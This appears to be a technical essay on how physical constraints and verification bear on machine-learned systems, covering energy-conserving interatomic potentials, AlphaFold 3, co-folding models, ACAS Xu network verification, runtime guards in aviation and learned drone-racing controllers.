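The error is a sideways push, 1% as strong as the true force at every point. When the particle circles anticlockwise at a distance of 1, this push always points along its path. One lap has a length of 2π, so the push does 2π × 0.01 = 0.063 units of work. A particle of mass 1 starts with a total energy of 1, so it returns to its starting point with about 6% more. As the orbit widens, the push strengthens, and after 100 laps the energy has grown more than 500-fold. A particle circling clockwise would lose energy, but any anticlockwise part of its motion would grow and eventually dominate.

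Now suppose a conservative model makes the spring 1% too stiff. The particle circles 0.5% too fast but never gains energy. This model still has the same average force error, the measure developers usually report, as the non-conservative model.

A force field can also give an energy that doesn't match its forces. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) compares two models of a two-atom molecule that predict identical, slightly wrong forces. The first gives the energy implied by those forces, and the second gives the true energy. The second model scores better on the usual error measures, and only comparing the forces with the slope of the energy reveals the mismatch.

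### Tests on liquid water

Bigi and colleagues trained two versions of the PET network on the same quantum calculations for water, one conservative and one that predicted forces directly. They also tested ORB v2, a general-purpose direct model that was then among the best on several materials benchmarks.

| Test on liquid water | PET, conservative | PET, direct | ORB v2, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
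| Time per step for 192 atoms | 19.4 ms | 8.6 ms | 11.9 ms |
| Net work round one closed loop | 0 | 132 meV | 15 meV |
| Heating with no outside energy | None | About 7°C per picosecond | About 70°C per picosecond |
| Excess temperature with a gentle thermostat | None detectable | 12.8°C | 51°C |
| Successful searches for a stable structure | 58% | 52% | 9% |

For the closed loop, the team rotated and deformed one water molecule, then returned it to its starting position while every other atom stayed still. In one loop, the direct PET model created energy equal to five times the room-temperature thermal energy scale of about 26 meV. ORB created less energy on this path, but a full simulation using it heated up ten times faster, so a single loop is a poor guide to how much a model violates energy conservation overall.

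At a heating rate of 7°C per picosecond (1,000 femtoseconds), simulated water at room temperature would pass its boiling point in about ten picoseconds. The team's constant-temperature runs lasted up to 1,000 picoseconds. Bigi and colleagues call direct models useless for constant-energy simulations.

Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady. A strong thermostat that acts on each atom separately kept both direct models within half a degree of the target. But it made molecules move through the liquid about five times more slowly, so the simulation had to run longer and the speed advantage disappeared. With a gentler thermostat that adjusts all the atoms together, ORB's hydrogen atoms were 36°C too hot and its oxygen atoms 70°C too cold, but these errors largely cancelled out, so the average temperature stayed within 1°C of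 the target.

Direct forces also caused problems in searches for stable structures, which move atoms along the forces until the forces vanish. Forces that create energy can keep pushing the atoms in circles. On small organic molecules, ORB succeeded in 1% of searches, compared with 92% and 94% for two conservative general-purpose models, SevenNet and MACE. On crystals, which were closer to its training data, ORB succeeded in 76%, compared with 97% and 99% for the other two. The criteria for success were strict. However, the direct PET model, which was trained specifically on water, did almost as well on water as its conservative counterpart. An accurate direct model violates conservation less because the forces it is trained to reproduce are conservative.

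The direct PET model's force errors were also about 30% larger, partly because it calculates the force on an atom from a limited neighbourhood. In a conservative model, the atom's position also affects the energies of its neighbours, which depend on atoms farther away, so the force depends on atoms up to about twice as far away. When the team increased the range of both models, the direct one improved by about 30% and the conservative one by about 10%. On much larger data sets, direct models can match conservative ones in accuracy, partly because their speed allows more training.

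### Restoring energy conservation

Bigi and colleagues' remedy keeps most of the speed of predicting forces directly. They first train a network to predict energies and forces separately, which takes less computation, and then continue training it so that the slope of the predicted energy also gives the correct forces. In their tests, this matched the accuracy of a model whose forces were computed from the energy throughout training, in about a third of the training time.

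The trained network can produce both kinds of force, which also speeds up simulations. The simulation uses direct forces at every step and corrects them with conservative forces every eighth step. This method ran about 20% slower than direct forces alone, whereas using conservative forces at every step nearly doubled the time. The corrected simulations of water were almost indistinguishable from fully conservative ones, but they became unstable when corrected only every sixteenth step.

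Other researchers are more optimistic about leaving constraints out. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that networks with no built-in physical constraints matched the best symmetric ones on large data sets, and that the unconstrained networks' problems took little effort to correct. *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy* (2025) gave five leading force fields extra training on each of seven compounds. Their force errors fell by a factor of 5 to 15, and the conservative and direct models became similarly accurate, although force accuracy alone cannot show whether a simulation will heat up.

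The leading developers have gone back to conservative forces, which are calculated from an energy. Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard for models of materials, listed 49 models in late November 2026, and the top 41 all calculated forces this way. The four models that predicted forces directly all dated from October 2024 and ranked between 42nd and 46th.

Direct models rank low mostly because of one test, which measures how well a model predicts the way vibrations carry heat through a crystal. This test counts for 40% of the overall score, and identifying stable crystals counts for half. EquiformerV2, the best direct model, scored 0.917 for identifying stable crystals, close to the leader's 0.935. On heat conduction, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible error, it scored 1.771 and the leader scored 0.081. If EquiformerV2's error had been 0.17, which a good conservative model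 from 2025 achieved, its overall score would have been about 0.88 instead of 0.56, enough for 14th place.

Matbench Discovery's *MLFF Phonon Modeling Metrics* explains that this test moves atoms slightly and measures how the forces change. The result depends on the slopes of the forces, and a model can predict forces well but get their slopes wrong, like the vinyl acetate networks. Conservative forces alone do not guarantee good slopes, since three weaker conservative models also had errors above 1.4. Later versions of both direct families switched to conservative forces, and the error fell from 1.73 to 0.21 for ORB and from 1.77 to 0.12 for Equiformer, although ORB's developers also used more training data.

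Developers can also train directly on the slopes. *PFT* (2026) introduced extra training on crystal vibrations for conservative force fields. This training reduced the heat-conduction error of one small model on the leaderboard from 0.446 to 0.307. The highest-ranked model also uses it.

### Rotational symmetry at scale

PET learns rotational symmetry from data augmentation rather than having it built in. The developer rotates the training examples at random and rotates the correct answers with them. According to EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026), a large version of PET reached the top of the Matbench Discovery leaderboard in February 2026. It calculates forces from an energy, which builds in energy conservation. Many of its rivals, including the MACE and NequIP families, build in both energy conservation and rotational symmetry.

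*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tests whether built-in symmetry is still useful when data and computing are plentiful. An equivariant network is built so that when its input is rotated, shifted or reflected, its output changes in the same way. The team simulated between 3 and 10 rigid objects falling and colliding, and trained networks to predict the objects' next positions. They compared an ordinary transformer, the general-purpose design behind most language models, with an equivariant transformer that was otherwise as similar as possible.

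With a fixed computing budget and little data, the equivariant network did much better than the ordinary one. Augmentation, which takes only a few lines of code, closed this gap, provided that the ordinary network could go through the data thousands of times with new rotations each time. Augmentation could therefore reduce the need for data almost as much as building in the symmetry did.

With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network still had about half the error of the ordinary one at every computing budget tested, over a thousandfold range. The fitted curves for the lowest error at a computing budget C were

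ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

In the middle of the range, these curves imply that the ordinary network would need about 14 times as much computing to match the equivariant one. This estimate is based on theoretical arithmetic operations, but the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time. Most or all of the advantage could therefore disappear in practice unless engineers wrote faster software for the equivariant design.

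Brehmer and colleagues tested only one task, using about a millionth of the training compute of the largest language models of the time. Their ordinary network also had some built-in structure, since its results did not depend on the order in which it received the parts of the objects. Both networks could move each object only as a rigid whole, a constraint that substantially improved the predictions in their tests.

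The advantage of symmetry on small data sets may also depend on how developers choose the data. Keane and colleagues trained three force fields on between 10,000 and 1.16 million atomic structures. MACE, whose internal features rotate with the molecule, usually did better than M3GNet, which uses only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged. But M3GNet did better when trained on 10,000 structures chosen by either of two methods that balance the chemistry. For all three models, the loss depended strongly on how closely the chemical elements in the training data matched those in the test data.

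### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Its final stage, the structure module, represents each amino acid as a rigid frame with a position and an orientation, and describes the side-chain atoms by the twist angles of their bonds. The module is equivariant, so the predicted shape does not depend on the protein's orientation. Training penalized chemically impossible shapes.

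Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* why they dropped this module. Removing most of its complexity from AlphaFold 2 had reduced accuracy only modestly. Its frames and twist angles were designed for amino acids and were awkward to extend to other molecules, and the penalties needed careful tuning. AlphaFold 3 instead uses diffusion, a method that starts with atoms in random positions and removes the noise step by step to produce a structure. It works on plain atomic coordinates and learns the symmetry from randomly rotated and shifted examples.

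AlphaFold 3 can predict complexes containing nearly every type of molecule in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. These include DNA, RNA, metal ions and drug-like molecules as well as proteins. It was more accurate than AlphaFold 2's successor for protein complexes, and it beat specialised tools in every category but one. On a benchmark of proteins with small molecules bound to them, it placed the small molecule within 2 Å of the correct position in 80.5% of cases, or 93.2% when given the binding site. But *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports continuing concern that benchmark cases resemble the training data. AlphaFold 3 also changed many things at once, so these gains do not isolate the effect of dropping the symmetry.

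Three kinds of physical error appeared:

- Wrong handedness. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, which can have very different effects in the body. AlphaFold 3 gave the wrong form in 4.4% of benchmark cases, even though its input included the correct one and its developers penalised errors of this kind when choosing among predictions.
- Overlapping atoms. Sometimes whole protein chains occupied the same space. A similar penalty made this rarer, and most of the remaining cases involved very large complexes of protein and DNA or RNA.
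- Invented order. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, but AlphaFold 3 could give them a plausible, compact one. Its developers greatly reduced this by adding predictions from the previous AlphaFold to the training data, because that model drew such stretches as long, loose ribbons.

Restoring rotational symmetry would not prevent these errors. Rotating a left-handed molecule cannot make it right-handed, so a rotationally symmetric network can still produce the wrong form. AlphaFold 2 got the handedness of ordinary amino acids from its fixed building blocks, but it had none for arbitrary drug molecules. Abramson and colleagues attribute the invented order to the switch to diffusion. The useful safeguards lost with the old module were its chemical building blocks and penalties.

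### Altered binding sites

A model can predict a structure free of overlaps without capturing why a drug binds. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics…*, tested for this problem by changing the amino acids that touch the bound molecule. They first replaced all of these amino acids with glycine, the smallest, which removed most of the attractions holding the molecule in place. In a second test they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket, and in a third they replaced each amino acid with one that has very different properties.

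They first tried these changes on CDK2, a human protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. After the glycine changes, AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, all left ATP in essentially the same position, even though the positively charged amino acids that had anchored the negatively charged ATP were gone. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, the models moved ATP to varying degrees but still favoured the old site, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms.

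CDK2 was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. The team therefore repeated the tests on the protein MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a structure that was not in the data. Three of the four models again kept the inhibitor in nearly the same place. Across 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the original position in more than half of the cases it had first predicted correctly, whichever change the team made. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80, it placed the molecule in its original position in 42–52% of cases after the changes, compared with 78% before.

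Nobody measured whether the altered proteins still bound the molecules, which weakens these tests. The models also had to place the molecule somewhere and had learned from complexes where binding had occurred, so the old site may have been their best guess after the glycine changes. The phenylalanine results are harder to excuse, because two atoms cannot occupy the same space.

The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a bound sugar, making it larger and less able to form hydrogen bonds, Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket after the first addition. AlphaFold 3 moved it gradually, and Boltz-1 was slowest to respond. The evidence therefore suggests that the models are strongly biased towards familiar binding sites and capture the physics only partially.

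Newer models have mostly kept AlphaFold 3's general design and added physical checks. Later versions of Boltz, for example, can apply soft constraints during prediction instead of training. These penalties push overlapping atoms apart and correct wrong handedness. They should help when phenylalanine fills a pocket, but they do much less for the glycine cases, where nothing overlaps and the error is in the attractions between the molecules.

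### What data can teach

Bigi and colleagues suggest that Sutton's bitter lesson may soon apply to this field. They think it may already hold for rotational symmetry but not for energy conservation. One difference is that rotational symmetry is easier to learn from data. Developers can rotate any training example to get another correct one, so they can produce as many examples of the symmetry as training requires. They can't do the same for energy conservation, which concerns how the force on one atom changes when another atom moves. They can penalize violations, but calculating the penalty exactly takes about three evaluations per atom, or 576 for the small water simulation.

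The other difference is whether small violations accumulate. AlphaFold 3 predicts a structure once, so a slight dependence on orientation causes a slight error. In a simulation, energy carries over from each step to the next, so directly predicted forces that add a little energy per step can eventually boil the simulated water. Long climate simulations had to keep the mass of air fixed for a similar reason.

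PET's imperfect symmetry does little harm, even in long simulations. Its predicted energy may depend slightly on a molecule's orientation, but the forces are still the negative gradient of that energy, so they do no net work around a closed loop. Users can check the symmetry by rotating the input and reduce the error by averaging predictions over several rotations.

Energy conservation is harder to restore afterwards. Bigi and colleagues rescaled the atoms' speeds at every step to keep the total energy constant. This stopped the simulation from running away, but different kinds of atom still settled at different temperatures because the rescaling did not correct the forces that had distributed the energy wrongly.

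## Aircraft collision avoidance and runtime guards

Aircraft software must meet stricter written requirements than most software, so it is a good test of whether a system must be transparent before anyone can verify it. The most studied example is a set of small neural networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid mid-air collisions. Nobody can read these networks, but people have used a solver to prove that they meet many of their requirements. Researchers later found that an aircraft following the networks' advice could still collide.

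### From a physical model to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of planned successors to the system that large commercial aircraft must carry today. Its designers built a simplified model of how two aircraft move, including the probabilities of different manoeuvres, and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. They solved the model in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes to find the best action in each situation. The aircraft looks up its advice during flight in the large table this produced.

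The table took more than 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers, according to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it, much as Dow's engineers trained a network on their physical reactor model. The 45 networks they ended up with need less than 3 MB. The system has seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning |
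|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, measured the same way |
| v_own | Speed of the aircraft itself |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advice |

The possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3° per second. Each network scores these five options, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters.

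Because ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can write a requirement as a set of ranges. "If the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, advise a turn" becomes limits on the distance, the two angles and the two speeds, plus the condition that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The requirement refers only to inputs and outputs, so ACAS Xu can be verified even if its hidden units don't mean anything. By contrast, nobody can write "there is a person on the runway" as ranges for the 150,000 pixel values in a camera image.

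### How a solver proves a property

Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum and applies the function max(0, x), so it passes on a positive sum unchanged (active) and otherwise outputs 0 (inactive). Both cases are linear, so once the solver has fixed which units are active, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs. Standard methods can then determine whether any input within the given ranges breaks the requirement.

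Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden units and the output

y = max(0, 3 − x) − 2·max(0, x − 1).

The requirement is that y must never be negative when x is between 0 and 1.5. Over this range 3 − x is always positive, so the solver knows that the unit is active and does not need to split it. The other unit switches at x = 1, which leaves two cases:

- Inactive (x ≤ 1): y = 3 − x, which is never below 2.
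- Active (x ≥ 1): y = 5 − 3x, which is never below 0.5.

That completes the proof. If the engineer widens the range to x = 2, the active case gives y = −1 there, and the solver returns x = 2 as a counterexample.

With 300 units, splitting every one would produce 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that Reluplex, the solver Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of this work by splitting as late as possible. It searches for an input that breaks the requirement, temporarily allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs the inconsistency, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the range of values that other units can take. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

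Earlier specialised solvers had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the 45. These 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. Proving one property on 41 of the networks took about 110 hours in total.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 broke a requirement that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and much slower. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the requirement. The remaining counterexample was a real error, in which a network's output differed from the original table. It confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

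### Network verification in 2026

Developers of such solvers now compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes 8 teams and 25 sets of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu check, though some of these checks originally took days.

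The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses a graphics processor to calculate upper and lower limits for the units, and splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose to give an answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

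The size of network these tools can handle depends on how much of the input space the requirement covers. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 pixel values. A small change leaves most units in the same state, so it creates few cases to check. The competition's neural safety certificates, by contrast, must meet their requirements over the whole range of states the controlled system can be in. These networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

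Transformers are harder to verify. The proposers deliberately kept the competition's two image transformers small, at about 70,000 parameters each, and the models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The competition's language problems use networks of about 4,000 parameters to classify sentences that a larger, unverified model has already turned into numbers. Proposals to prove things about advanced AI also face this gap in scale.

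Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. A network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% of the images would remain correctly classified under any such change. For changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider network trained for the smaller change was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3% of the images and ran out of time on 14%, compared with 7% for the narrower network.

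Verifiers can also check some of the rules that process engineers build into their models. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, with requirements that the estimate move in the right direction when certain inputs change. These checks cover only inputs near chosen data points, whereas Aspen's bounded derivative network guarantees the sign of a gain for every possible input. However, checking afterwards lets the developer use an ordinary network.

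The verifiers make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner had one such failure, and an unfinished newcomer had 955. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Rounding errors

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after almost every operation, and different software rounds differently. If the right answer wins by a margin of only 0.0000001, rounding can reverse the result.

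Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then searched the certified range for a change that did alter it when the network ran on a real computer. They tested 64 images with five ways of running the network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes.

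The images were chosen to be near the limit, so the failure rate in normal use should not be expected to be a quarter. A verifier can leave a safety margin, but Jia and Rinard stress that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing. It can also account for the largest possible rounding error, though the proof then applies only to particular software and hardware. Another option is to restrict the network's numbers to a coarse grid, so that rounding can remove any error completely. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic and acknowledged that their safeguards against error did not make Reluplex's proofs fully sound.

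### Collisions in the closed loop

The ACAS Xu proofs have a more serious limitation. They cover one piece of advice at a time, but a collision depends on a whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft responds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore checked the networks together with equations for the aircraft's motion. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

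They rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before giving them to the networks. This made the set of possible inputs finite, so a program could check it by running the networks, whatever their size or internal design. The program started from every situation in which the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other and worked backwards second by second. It looked for a path from a starting distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) along which the networks' advice would have brought them that close.

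The program usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions still occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one encounter, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°. Those numbers describe the same direction, but the network received them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. An input that repeated every full turn would have removed the jump.

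Random simulation was poor at finding such cases. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and usually none when they were approaching the same altitude. Even 150 million encounters at the same altitude produced no collision in which the aircraft's own speed exceeded 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

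Bak and Tran did prove safety for the rounded system when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. That range starts at about 1,100 km/h, well above an airliner's cruising speed, so the proof has little practical use. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision when using the original networks.

These results concern an early prototype. Bak and Tran did not test the original table in the same encounters, so some of the collisions may come from the table, or from situations that a slow aircraft cannot escape. The results still show that a network can satisfy a correct requirement about individual pieces of advice and fail to prevent collisions. Both kinds of proof treated the networks as opaque. The second kind needed a short list of physical inputs and a model of the aircraft's motion.

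### Conformance

A proof that models an aircraft's motion applies to a real aircraft only if the model covers what the aircraft does. A model that assumes a turn of exactly 3° per second doesn't, because no aircraft turns that precisely. Engineers can allow for this by giving the model a range of possible behaviour instead of a single prediction. The model is conformant if its range includes everything the real system can do. Proving that a conformant model can never reach a dangerous state proves the same for the real system.

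In practice engineers have only recordings, so they widen the model's uncertainty until it covers all of them. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, describe how to do this for models with different amounts of structure:

- White-box: the software only has to find the smallest uncertainties that cover the recordings.
- Grey-box: the software also estimates the unknown constants.
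- Black-box: the software first searches for suitable equations by repeatedly altering and recombining candidate formulas, then adds uncertainty to the best one.

Any of the three can cover the recordings, but models with less structure tend to need a wider range. In simulated tests, Lützow and Althoff compared each model's range with that of the true system. On average, the white-box range was the same size, the best grey-box method's was 1.02 times as large, and the better black-box method's was 6.5 times as large. The averages exclude failed runs, and the black-box methods were tested only on the two nonlinear systems, so the black-box figure is not directly comparable. A wide range is safe, but a controller that must allow for every possibility in it will reject many harmless manoeuvres.

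They also tested the white-box and grey-box methods on a real automated vehicle, using 84 recordings to set the uncertainty and 304 others to check it. The white-box range contained 98.9% of the new measurements, and the grey-box range 93.6%. Both ranges contained every measurement only after the team tripled the uncertainties.

Lützow and Althoff therefore offer no guarantee for unseen data. If measurements from the draining tank stay within 0.02 of the square-root law between 1 and 2 m, an engineer would allow an error of 0.02 either way. That allowance is far too small at 4 m if there is a hidden overflow pipe.

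### Runtime guards

Engineers can also leave the complex controller unverified and put a runtime guard around it, a simple, separately checked component that intervenes when a safety limit is near. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained the reasoning behind one such design, Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better than the simple backup controller. For the backup, engineers can work out in advance the set of states from which it can always recover. The guard hands control to the backup if the system could leave that set before the next check. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller backed up by one based on the older 747's control laws.

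The guard doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller can be a neural network or even a person. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with automatic ground-collision avoidance, which has saved more than ten pilots. It is meant mainly to protect pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up sharply, then returns control to the pilot.

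A guard of this kind needs a reliable physical model of the danger. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30° at 250 metres per second, and takes 1.5 seconds to roll level before it pulls up at 5 g. It loses about 190 m during the roll and 210 m during the pull-up, so the recovery must start at least 400 m above the ground. If the aircraft can pull only 4 g, it needs about 470 m, and a guard that acted at 400 m would be too late. The terrain map must also be accurate, but the ground does not move, and gravity and the aircraft's turning ability are well understood.

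The guard also needs a safe fallback. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so its fallback must be a safe manoeuvre. Pulling up is nearly always safe when the danger is the ground, but the right manoeuvre for avoiding another aircraft depends on what that aircraft does next. ACAS Xu is itself a kind of guard, and it caused a collision in Bak and Tran's second example.

Finally, the guard must have enough time to use its fallback. The slow aircraft in Bak and Tran's first example received correct advice too late. The simplest remedy is to act earlier, but a guard that acts too early interrupts manoeuvres that would have been safe. The designers of the F-16 system therefore ranked avoiding a crash below doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, since pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering with low flying. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective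 On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that replacing an AI system with a traditional one at a safety threshold works for many kinds of AI but limits what the AI can do. A more accurate physical model lets the guard wait longer before it acts, so it restricts the AI less.

### The position of aviation regulators

DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, calls for developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and to account for any code that serves no requirement. Such tracing doesn't work for a neural network, because no individual weight implements a requirement. Formal proof may fill part of the gap. In an account included by Ladner and colleagues, Collins Aerospace calls assessing a trained network's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that it has no unintended functions. The company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency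 (EASA) published a study of formal methods for this purpose in 2023.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that finish learning before they enter service. Developers must define the conditions of use, show that the training data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the model is stable and works on new data. They should also provide explanations that suit the people who use or investigate a system, but they do not have to use a model whose weights a person can read. In November 2025, EASA made its first proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation.

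The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes systems with fixed behaviour from those that continue to learn in use. It recommends starting with applications where a failure would do little harm and moving gradually to more critical ones. At the end of 2025, neither agency had an established route for approving a neural network in a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

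Runtime guards fit more easily into existing practice because developers can verify them as conventional software. The standards organisation ASTM has published a method for using such guards to limit the behaviour of aircraft with complex functions. The 2020 industry standard for ACAS Xu kept the lookup tables.

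## Racing drones and legged robots

Racing drones and walking research robots don't need certification, so designers can choose their controllers on performance alone. For years, designers used physical models and readable plans. Many have since switched to neural networks because the older controllers could not use the hardware's full capability.

### Planning a path and following it

The older design, optimal control, uses a physical model to predict how the machine will move in response to its motors. A planner uses the model to calculate a path, often with a time for each point. A controller compares the machine's actual state with the plan many times a second and corrects any difference, usually by model predictive control. An engineer can inspect the plan before the machine moves and, after a crash, check whether the plan was bad or the machine failed to follow it.

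In the newer design, a neural network called a policy receives the machine's state and outputs commands, with no plan in between. Designers train it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing the task well.

In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared the two designs on a drone that had to fly through seven gates as fast as possible. One of the two structured controllers, trajectory tracking, follows the fastest possible trajectory, which takes hours to compute in advance. The other, contouring control, follows a path but chooses its own timing, balancing speed against distance from the path. Both controllers used a simple physical model of the drone, and the policy was trained in a simulator built on the same model.

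The team tested all three controllers in that simple simulation, in a second one with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. Each simulated test used 50 random starting positions. The simple simulation also varied thrust and drag at random, so the controllers' model was never exactly right.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
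| Realistic simulation | No lap, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No lap, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the simple simulation, the structured controllers were slightly faster than the policy when they finished. But they often crashed, and they crashed more often as the drone differed more from the model.

Engineers can make the structured controllers more reliable by slowing them down. Earlier researchers flew trajectory tracking with a reduced thrust limit and finished every time, with a lap of 6.12 s. Others had an expert tune contouring control at the track and averaged 5.8 s. These laps are 14% and 8% slower than the policy's, which is a fair estimate of the lost capability, although the policy also failed in 15% of its real flights.

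### A slightly wrong goal

Song and colleagues considered whether the policy succeeded because reinforcement learning was a better optimiser or because it was given a better goal. To test the first explanation, they trained a network to follow the time-optimal trajectory, with the same penalty for deviations that the predictive controller used. Both failed in the realistic simulation, and the network followed the trajectory less closely than the predictive controller did, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser.

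The second test used two networks trained with the same algorithm. One was rewarded for following the trajectory and the other for getting closer to the next gate. Both flew well in the simple simulation, but only the network rewarded for approaching gates passed every gate in the realistic one. Neither was trained with randomised physics, so the difference was due only to the training goal.

Following a plan can cause a drone to crash. Suppose the plan requires full thrust and an acceleration of 20 m/s², but a weak battery allows only 18 m/s². After two seconds, the drone has flown 36 m instead of the planned 40 m, and it cannot catch up because it is already at full thrust. Being 4 m behind is harmless in itself, but the controller treats the gap as an error to remove. If the planned position has already turned a corner, the quickest way to close the gap is to cut the corner, and the drone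 may hit the gate. A policy rewarded for approaching the gate does not follow a timed plan, so it has no such gap to close.

The goal was misspecified here, as well as the physics. Staying close to the planned trajectory means racing well only if the model used to plan it is right.

The policy's own goal was also a substitute. Its reward at each step was

(previous distance to the gate) − (new distance to the gate) − 0.01 × (rate of rotation),

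with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. The real goal is a short lap, but a reward that comes only at the end of a lap is too rare for a network to learn from easily. On the way to one gate, the distance terms add up to the same total however long the drone takes. Speed pays because a faster drone passes more gates in the same time, and because training gives less weight to later rewards. This substitute goal works better than the trajectory because it doesn't specify how the drone should reach the gate.

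Song and colleagues didn't test a predictive controller with the gate-progress goal, because standard optimal control methods cannot optimise it. So the choice of method still limits which goals a designer can use. The time-optimal trajectory was also an especially fragile plan, because it leaves no thrust for corrections. The flights at 6.12 s followed a gentler plan and were reliable. The experiments therefore show that planning is at its greatest disadvantage when a machine has to work at its physical limits.

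After ten minutes of training on an ordinary workstation, the policy also beat three professional human pilots, including two international champions. It had an advantage because it received almost exact position data from 36 motion-capture cameras.

### Drone races since 2025

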